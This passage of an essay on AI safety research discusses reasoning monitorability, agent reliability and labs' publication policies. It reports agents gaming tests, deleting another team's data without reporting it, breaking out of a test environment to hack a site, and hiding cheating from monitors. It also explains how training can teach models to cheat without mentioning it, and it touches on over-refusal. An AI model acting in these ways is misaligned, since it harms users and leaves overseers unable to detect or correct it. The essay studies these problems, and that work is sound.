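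To train a model on the date bug, a developer would have it attempt the repair several times. Each attempt consists of some reasoning followed by an edit, and a program scores the edit by running the tests. One common method, which DeepSeek published in 2024, then compares the attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how much more or less likely training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt. Suppose one attempt out of four begins by listing everything that calls parse(), and only that attempt passes all 242 tests. It scores 1 and the others score 0, so $A_i$ is about 1.7 for that attempt and about −0.6 for each of the others. Training therefore makes the model more likely to list the callers first, although nobody told it to or judged that step, and over many tasks the model learns to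 plan.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains that this training changes the reasoning only to the extent that the change improves the final answer, because nobody grades the reasoning directly. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the answer would lose points for, such as an intention to cheat. When an ordinary chat model writes out its thoughts on request, those thoughts are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In this respect, a modern agent's reasoning may be more candid than AutoGPT's was.

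Modern agents are readable mainly because of how language models work, rather than because people designed the text that passes between their parts, as Christiano expected. Most language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers and pass information only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from a late layer in an early one, the model has to write text and read it back. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most about 100 steps of computation in a row before it writes anything, but up to about 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens.

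Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use written reasoning as working memory when a task is hard enough. People can usually understand this reasoning because the models first learned from human text. But the text may still leave out something relevant, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with meanings that readers wouldn't recognize.

Agents can plan without text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, through reinforcement learning. The agent built and refined a world model and a plan entirely inside its network.

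So the first premise was wrong about the design of agents but partly right about the result. People can still read much of an agent's planning, but they have lost many of the interfaces that would have let them correct or replace one part of the agent.

### Useful agents that cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average cheating rate for each of 20 models across 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the agent attempts each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB that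 another team was still using and did not report it.

The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
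| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so a model does not have to cheat more to be useful. The differences in cheating rates probably come largely from how developers train their models, though the tracker cannot separate the effects of training from those of ability. A low average can also hide a weakness in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%.

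The evidence is less favourable to Christiano's second premise, which was about timing. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. That is a serious case of gaming an objective. Three months later, OpenAI's agents could still complete only about half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so at least in research, serious gaming came before human-level usefulness. The order is harder to judge in coding, where agents are stronger.

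Cheating on small tasks may also lead to worse behavior. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

AISI studied cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, whose rules limited what models could attack. It did not prompt any of them to cheat. A second language model checked each agent's reasoning and actions for violations. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the second model may have missed some. All five frontier models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described their behavior as wrong less than half the time.

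The models' reasoning was more informative than their answers. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Readable reasoning therefore helped people recognise the cheating but did not prevent it.

None of these studies shows that readable planners cheat less than unreadable ones. A direct test would take two agents of equal ability, one that reasons in text and one that reasons inside its network, and compare how often each causes harm under the same oversight.

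### What a monitor can learn from written reasoning

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict an agent's behavior, especially misbehavior, from its reasoning. The monitor is usually another language model, since agents write far more than people could read. Monitorability differs from legibility, which means only that people can understand the text, and from faithfulness, which means that the text gives the real reasons for the behavior.

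Suppose an agent plans to make a failing date test pass by adding a special case for that test. If it writes down this plan, a monitor can catch it, even if the agent never explains why it preferred the shortcut. If the agent instead writes a clear account of a proper repair and then adds the special case, a monitor that reads only its reasoning will miss the change.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring can work: a model needs to think in writing on difficult tasks, and it often does so on easier ones anyway. The need to write offers much stronger protection, because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning can stop. METR (2025) describes supporting experiments at Google DeepMind, in which reasoning was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task.

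Models have often been surprisingly open about misbehaving in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote reasoning such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and a way to comply, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user. It even discussed the concealment in its reasoning, though someone who read only the answer would have missed the violation.

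METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes real cases of agents exceeding their authority or deceiving people. In 25 of them the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is encouraging, but an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list.

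Written reasoning can also mislead. Anwar and colleagues cite studies in which models left out things that had influenced them, justified decisions after making them, or did not mention that they were cheating. They also cite work from 2025, some of it at OpenAI, in which monitors often did substantially better with access to the reasoning. The two findings are compatible because a monitor needs only enough information to raise an alarm, not a full explanation.

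A more basic limit is that some harmful actions require little thought. Breaking into a well-defended network takes a long plan, but an agent that already controls a company's payments could do great damage with one command. Korbak and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people trust agents with more important work. Models may also learn to do more reasoning internally, so that they need to write out their reasoning on fewer tasks.

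### What happens when developers train on the reasoning

Developers can destroy monitorability by trying to improve it. If a monitor finds a model thinking about cheating, for example, an obvious response is to penalise such thoughts in training.

A model can avoid such a penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt has a 40% chance of earning one point, while a shortcut always earns one point, minus half a point if the model mentions it. On average, an honest attempt then earns 0.4 points, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and a shortcut it doesn't mention earns 1, so training would favour the last.

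Google found a similar pattern when it analysed an existing training run to estimate how training affected a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

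If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 at the end, and the silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was cheating much less.

In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ in a large run.

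Brendan Long summarises a rule from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the reasoning they read to find out what it is doing. This may not be enough. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also make its reasoning look good. Developers might also read the reasoning to find tasks on which models cheat and then fix those tasks, but the cheating that remains would be the kind that models do not mention in their reasoning.

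The rule conflicts with the process supervision that Ought supported, because rewarding good steps trains the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues accept that such training might make models reason more safely but warn that the reasoning might then reflect the models' decisions less faithfully. They still think a developer could reasonably choose process supervision if it greatly improved a model's behavior and made the model only slightly harder to monitor.

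### Training reasoning to be informative

Anwar and colleagues found a way to train the reasoning without telling the model what a monitor is looking for. Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For a prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. Each pair receives the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \log \frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)},$$

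where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an output and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, which had a probability of 80% after the reasoning in that attempt. After the reasoning from three other attempts, the same letter would have had probabilities of 10%, 10% and 20%. The average of the four is 30%, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If the reasoning were so vague that the letter was equally likely after all four attempts, the reward would be zero.

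A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code between its reasoning and its output. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model when the same reasoning starts to produce different outputs. For example, if "edit parse()" used to lead to an edit of parse(), it should still do so.

The researchers first tested the method on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, after training it to reason more briefly. Developers train for brevity to save money, but it can remove steps that a monitor needs. Another model rated how complete and how understandable the reasoning was, each from 0 to 4, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. On difficult science questions, this score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps of training for brevity. The method then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. It recovered only 24% on competition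 mathematics, a kind of problem not used in training.

In a second experiment, they trained a smaller model to pass the programming tests it could see with code that did not really work, and to hide this from a monitor. The monitor then caught only 1.4% of these cheats. The table shows how well the monitor did after further training. The last two columns apply its accuracy to an invented set of 1,000 runs, 80 of which involve cheating.

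| Model | Cheats caught | Honest runs flagged | Cheats caught in 1,000 runs | False alarms in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide its cheating | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1 | 27 |
| Reward for informative reasoning only | 54.5% | 20.1% | 44 | 185 |
| Reward and penalty together | 37.4% | 3.9% | 30 | 36 |

The full method had a somewhat lower detection rate but far fewer false alarms. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain, because training a model only to write at a similar length raised detection to just 3.9%.

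Some of the improvement may come from the model shifting to an approach that is easier to explain, rather than revealing more of what it would have done anyway. Either change would be useful to an overseer. With the full method, the model also solved 48.6% of problems honestly, more than with the main alternatives.

These results on deliberately degraded models are encouraging. The method also improved the prediction of unsafe behavior in models the researchers had not degraded, across three benchmarks. But it trains the reasoning, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids, and its safety depends on the difference between rewarding information and penalising particular thoughts. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to selectively hide its reasoning.

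### Working on readability or on planning

This evidence favours research on readability itself over research that improves planning in the hope that readability will follow. Improving planning can easily make agents less readable. Someone might reduce the computation a planner needs by shortening its reasoning, as in the first of these experiments. Other researchers are designing models that reason in a latent space, using strings of numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. World models that predict in a latent space, such as MuZero's, have the same drawback.

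Korbak and colleagues suggest several kinds of research that would test readability, most of which would do little to help developers build better planners. One is to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. If an agent can hide a fault from all 242 tests without writing any reasoning, a monitor that reads its reasoning offers little protection. Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the behavior changes, or have one team try to get harmful actions past another team's monitor.

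Training for monitorability could have more spillover. Anwar and colleagues found that their method preserved or improved accuracy on two of their benchmarks, and a company might also value brief reasoning that remains informative. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed standard, researchers should report the effects on both monitorability and capabilities. Planning researchers could likewise report how well a monitor can predict their agent's behavior before and after their changes, alongside the agent's success rate.

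Defenders of readable agents can reply that imperfect monitoring is still valuable. A monitor that catches 37.4% of cheating runs has about a 90% chance of catching an agent at least once if it cheats five times:

$$1 - (1 - 0.374)^5 \approx 0.90$$

This calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. An agent that knows how to hide one kind of cheating might avoid detection every time, so the calculation fits habitual carelessness better than deliberate deception.

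They can also reply that fragility is a reason to work on readability now. A cheaper training method or a new architecture might make agents' reasoning unreadable, so research that helps developers notice and avoid this could matter a great deal. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results with their models and consider returning to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists what developers would need to do before they could use a system's reasoning to argue that it is safe. They would have to keep the reasoning monitorable or train another model to translate it, and show that the system could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

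Developers still know little about how easily models could hide their thoughts. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. This control makes the model's reasoning weaker evidence of good behavior, though it does not show that the model hides anything.

The reply is a good argument for studying and protecting readable reasoning, but a weaker one for building better planners, because researchers can study the agents that companies already sell.

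## Whether making agents more reliable is safety work

Many researchers want to make agents more reliable, and some regard this as safety work because it prevents accidents. An agent can delete the wrong files, for example, even after writing out its whole plan for overseers to read. But companies want reliable agents too, and an agent with a harmful goal is more dangerous if it rarely makes mistakes. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reliability", which covers several properties, including one that is almost the same as capability.

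### Five meanings of reliability

In everyday use, reliability means average success, so an agent that completes 90% of its tasks is more reliable than one that completes 60%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead measures four other properties, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Property | What it means | Example of a failure |
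|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way each time | It approves a refund request three times and refuses the same request twice |
| Robustness | It copes with changed conditions | It understands "Friday morning" but not "Friday AM" |
| Predictability | Its confidence shows when it will succeed | It is 90% sure of its answers, but only 55% are right |
| Safety | Its failures do limited damage | It permanently deletes shared documents instead of misnaming a folder |

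To measure consistency, they run each task five times and calculate $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0.

Suppose agents A and B both have an average success rate of 60%. A always completes the same six tasks out of ten, while B has a 60% chance on every attempt at every task. Over many attempts, A would score 1 for consistency and B only 0.04. People can give A only the six tasks it completes, but they can't predict when B will fail.

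The customer-service benchmark τ-bench measures the same difference with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task. With five attempts, A scores 60% and B scores $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The more common pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which gives A 60% and B 99%. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, written for newcomers to AI evaluation, recommends pass^k for measuring reliability and lists such work alongside tests for scheming and sabotage.

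The safety score multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violation is, then subtracts the result from 1. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of runs would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

### How small errors add up

Average success is hard to separate from capability because errors accumulate over a long task. If every step must succeed, and each has an independent chance $p$ of doing so, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. The agent completes half of its tasks when their length is

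$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step tenfold lets it complete tasks about ten times longer. METR's measure of this, the time horizon, would grow by the same factor, so making each step more reliable and making the agent able to complete longer tasks are the same improvement.

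In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data roughly fitted a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Under that model, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, would be 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be 69 times shorter. But METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on.

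Real errors are not independent, partly because agents can notice and repair them. A coding agent that breaks a test can run the tests again and fix its edit. A mistake can also cause others, as when an agent misreads an instruction early on and acts on that misreading at every later step.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that differences between tasks can also make failure rates appear to decline, even if the risk within each task never changes. Suppose half of a set of tasks have a 5% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average chance of failure on the first step is 2.55%. After 100 steps, the agent has failed at nearly all the difficult tasks, so the average for the tasks still running is about 0.13%. The agent gets through 100 steps on about 46% of the tasks, compared with 8% if every step carried an independent 2.55% risk. METR's results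 suggest that tasks do differ a lot, since GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks near its time horizon and always failed at others.

### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. They repeated each task, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also asked the agents how confident they were, and had a language model check for violations such as incorrect refunds.

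Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer agents broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their average success better. Consistency improved little, even after the researchers corrected an early formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero. Agents handled failed tools well but were often sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, although arachnemag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a commentary on other recent benchmarks, says nearly all of those benchmarks support these concerns about reliability.

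Rabanser and colleagues consider their four properties independent of capability. Yet the scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives their full results, have the following rank correlations with accuracy, where 1 means that two measures put the agents in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.90 |
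| Safety | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.58 |
| Robustness | 0.50 |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.88 |

More accurate agents tend to be more reliable, though reliability improves more slowly. Between the lowest and highest scores in the tracker, accuracy rises from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 15 agents.

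The correlation for predictability comes partly from the formula. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. If it succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90%, it scores 0.91. In both cases its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help anyone tell which tasks it will fail.

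Discrimination measures only that ability. It is the chance that an agent is more confident about a task it completes than about one it fails, so guessing scores 0.5. Discrimination's rank correlation with accuracy is only about 0.42. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than guessing.

### "Safetywashing"

In 2024, a larger study looked for the same overlap in safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety if the two rose together. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave model $i$ the capability score

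$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its result on benchmark $j$, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis chose the weights $w_j$ that made the models' scores vary as much as possible. This one score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, and compared the two rankings. The table shows some of the correlations, with every measure scored so that higher is safer. For the two calibration measures, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU instead of the capability score.

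| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Calibration and accuracy together | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
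| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models improve, because scaling will probably fix the others. A property can still be important if its benchmark correlates strongly with capability, and a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good.

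Those results describe models from 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of them in its main analysis. It used a different method but also found that some safety benchmarks, including several on ethics and bias, tracked capability more closely than they tracked each other. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or wrongly refuse harmless ones, measured something distinct. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

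The relationship between capability and safety is less clear for agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, though it weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the set to 40 models. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and agents' tendency to avoid dangerous tools.

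Small samples can mislead here. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Fewer accidents and more deployment

Accidents are the most direct reason to count reliability work as safety work. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's approval. Neither accident required an attacker or an agent with a harmful goal of its own. In Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to an inquiry about agent security, the same researchers stress that agents fail "even without adversaries".

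Safeguards also need reliable parts. If a monitor's verdict depends on how a request is worded, an attacker can keep rewording it until the request passes. Consistent agents are easier to test as well. An agent that does serious damage in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 test runs without causing any. If it always acted the same way in a given situation, one test of that situation would reveal the problem.

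But customers also pay for reliability. *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026) reports second-hand that nearly 95% of AI pilot projects never reach regular use. Rabanser and colleagues call reliability a "hard prerequisite" for agents that work without human review. Better reliability would therefore lead companies to use more agents and check them less. If the accident rate fell from 1% to 0.2% while use grew tenfold, the number of accidents would double.

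A more reliable agent is also better at carrying out a harmful plan. If errors are independent, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise the chance of completing a 100-step cyberattack from 37% to 90%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend. They also expect reliability evaluation to help accelerate model development, which they regard as a benefit.

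Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Princeton study, disagree in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* about how much the need for reliability will slow the effects of AI. Narayanan thinks research agents became useful before shopping agents partly because their errors do less harm, and he saw no sign that more computing power alone would solve the reliability problem. Cotra worries that companies could use simulations and internal deployment to build a general system as robust as a person, then release it into an unprepared world. If Narayanan is right, reliability researchers could remove one of the main limits on deployment.

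However, unreliability is a poor safeguard. Narayanan argues that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, so that safety does not depend on this being difficult. Time horizons are doubling every few months, so any protection that agents' mistakes provide will probably not last long. This is a good reason to build other safeguards, but it does not follow that safety researchers should help remove the mistakes sooner.

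### A test for reliability projects

Whether a reliability project counts as safety work depends on whether it improves reliability without raising general capability, and whether developers would fund it anyway. The first criterion applies Hendrycks and Mazeika's safety-capabilities balance to agents, and the second concerns counterfactual impact.

To answer the first question, researchers should compare agents with similar success rates on ordinary tasks. Using the same model is not enough, because a new scaffold can make that model more capable. They should also choose a measure that doesn't rise automatically with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often hold the model constant at first but stop once a benchmark becomes popular.

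To answer the second question, it helps to know whether commercial agents are already improving and whether customers would notice the difference. The table applies the test to four kinds of project.

| Project | Improves at fixed capability? | Would developers fund it anyway? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | Mostly no | Yes | Mostly capability work |
| Asking before irreversible actions | Yes | Partly | Safety work |
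| Calibrated refusal | Yes | Partly | Safety work, if it improves discrimination |
| Longer task completion | No | Yes | Capability work |

Most error recovery helps agents finish tasks, even though it sounds like safety work. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of them, 0.1% of steps have a lasting error. Its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. Developers already seem good at some of this, since 12 of the 15 agents in the Princeton tracker kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Teaching agents to undo the damage after they give up on a task would be an exception, because it makes failures less harmful without making success more common.

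Asking before irreversible actions does better on both questions. An agent that checks with its user before deleting a database is safer even if it completes no more tasks. Developers have some reason to fund this, because accidents drive customers away, but customers also dislike interruptions and may want agents that work overnight. Researchers should count needless questions as well as dangerous actions, because an agent that asked about everything would look safe until its user started approving requests without reading them. A scaffold that blocks deletions until a person approves them can stop an agent with bad goals, whereas a habit of asking learned in training might not.

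Calibrated refusal means an agent declines, or hands to a person, the tasks it is likely to get wrong. Suppose an agent would complete 80 of 100 tasks and fail the other 20. If it refuses 20 tasks and chooses well, it might avoid 16 failures and give up only four successes, leaving 76 tasks done correctly and four done badly. If an agent with the same underlying ability refuses 20 at random, on average 64 will be done correctly and 16 done badly.

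Developers already appear to be improving average calibration, so outside researchers would probably add more by working on discrimination. They should also check whether models are too cautious. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example from R-Judge, a benchmark that tests how well models spot unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions. A program that labelled every record unsafe would get a higher headline score than five of the 21 models, although it would be useless as a monitor.

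Work that helps agents complete longer tasks fails the test on both questions, because time horizons measure that ability and companies sell it. To present this work as safety research, a team would have to show that the new agent also does less damage on tasks the old one could already complete.

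## What safety organisations and funders have done

Few safety organisations have published a rule specifically about planning or world models. Their rules cover whether to do research that could make AI more capable and whether to share the results. Some keep most of their research secret, while Anthropic sells some of the most capable agents available. Funders face a similar decision when someone who builds agents submits a good proposal for measuring them.

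### Keeping research secret by default

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, stopped publishing most of its new results. According to MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, staff would release a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI wanted a theory of powerful optimisers that people could align. Because planning is a form of optimisation, such a theory might also have helped people build better planners. MIRI explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by calculating a lower and an upper limit for each result, but it doesn't make computers faster. If alignment theory turned out like that, MIRI would want everyone to have it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph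 by itself, but it was central to the discovery of neural networks that can. MIRI thought it was very hard to tell in advance which example an insight would resemble, because new ideas might follow from it five or ten years later.

Secrecy also helped MIRI's researchers think. Those who worried about where a line of thought might lead tended to avoid it. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This benefit doesn't depend on the ideas being dangerous, and MIRI said it had gained from the policy even when the fears later seemed "paranoid or silly".

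MIRI expected the drawbacks to be substantial. It would have more trouble recruiting researchers, getting useful criticism and persuading donors to support its work. Outsiders might also waste time rediscovering what it already knew.

It considered the danger smaller if AGI was close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how companies built it. By that reasoning, the case for keeping basic theory secret is weaker now than in 2018. The reasoning doesn't apply to a planning method that works with existing models, which a company could use immediately.

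Conjecture's more detailed *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Staff label each project secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, while staff can share a private one with a group, such as another safety organisation. Any technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Staff can publish it only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Anyone who deliberately leaks information, including senior managers, loses their job.

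Conjecture limits access even among its own staff because secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. With five people it is 77%.

Conjecture's policy covers even some published methods. If outsiders learned that Conjecture was using a known technique to train networks faster, it would count this as a leak, because it could draw attention to the technique. A description of ARC Evals' tests was enough to inspire AutoGPT's creator, which supports this concern. But a similar rule for agents would have prevented METR from reporting which models work best with its planning scaffold, information that other evaluators need.

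### Limiting spillover and working at the frontier

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, says on its *AI Safety Research* page that it does not pursue research that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities. This policy would exclude a planning algorithm whose only safety benefit was that better plans cause fewer accidents, but it would allow a tool that detects dangerous plans.

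Hendrycks and a colleague have applied the same reasoning to world models. They advised against building better general world models as a way to teach AI systems to judge actions by their consequences, because this would probably advance capabilities too. They also warned that training agents to do better in cooperative games might improve their general planning ability. They were less worried that making systems safer also makes them easier to sell, because they expected this to hasten dangerous AI much less than working directly on capabilities would.

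Even with its rule, the center has worked on agents and measured capabilities. The capability benchmarks listed on its page include Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much remote work AI can automate. In September 2026 it released CheatBench, which gives agents difficult assignments and opportunities to cheat.

The US National Science Foundation set a similar limit in a 2023 call for AI safety research, excluding proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising performance on ordinary tasks. A commenter pointed out that this leaves room for other spillovers. For example, a tool that shows how a model works could qualify even if it were more useful for improving the model than for making it safe.

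Anthropic chose to build frontier models itself. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it wrote that AI could begin to have an enormous impact within a decade, and that the company had focused on releasing safety research of broad value. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted its models to be near the frontier so that its safety experiments would be relevant, but not at the very front, where they would intensify the race. The commenter thought Claude's release had already gone beyond what the public could use elsewhere.

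Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and subsequent models that it described as advancing the frontier. Critics say these releases contradicted the impression its leaders had given early investors and staff that it would release only "second-best" models, and that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. One person who later joined the company remembers its early strategy differently, as thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. By this person's account, Anthropic then made its strategy more explicit by promising to train and release models only within the limits of its responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments.

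Anthropic's approach to publishing has changed less. *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, a forum thread on publication policies, quotes Anthropic as saying that it considers no research area "blanket safe to publish". Anthropic weighs the safety benefit of each release against how much it would accelerate AI capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases. It was still withholding research details in October 2026, as its cuts to METR's assessment show. Anthropic evidently thinks it can advance agents responsibly if it keeps its methods private, but its products still show competitors what is possible.

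The table applies the four organisations' rules to a new planning algorithm that would make agents both more capable and less prone to accidents.

| Organisation | Could it do the research? | Could it publish the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Yes | Only after an explicit decision, usually for a specific safety benefit |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Yes, as a secret project | Only with the team's agreement and strong outside support |
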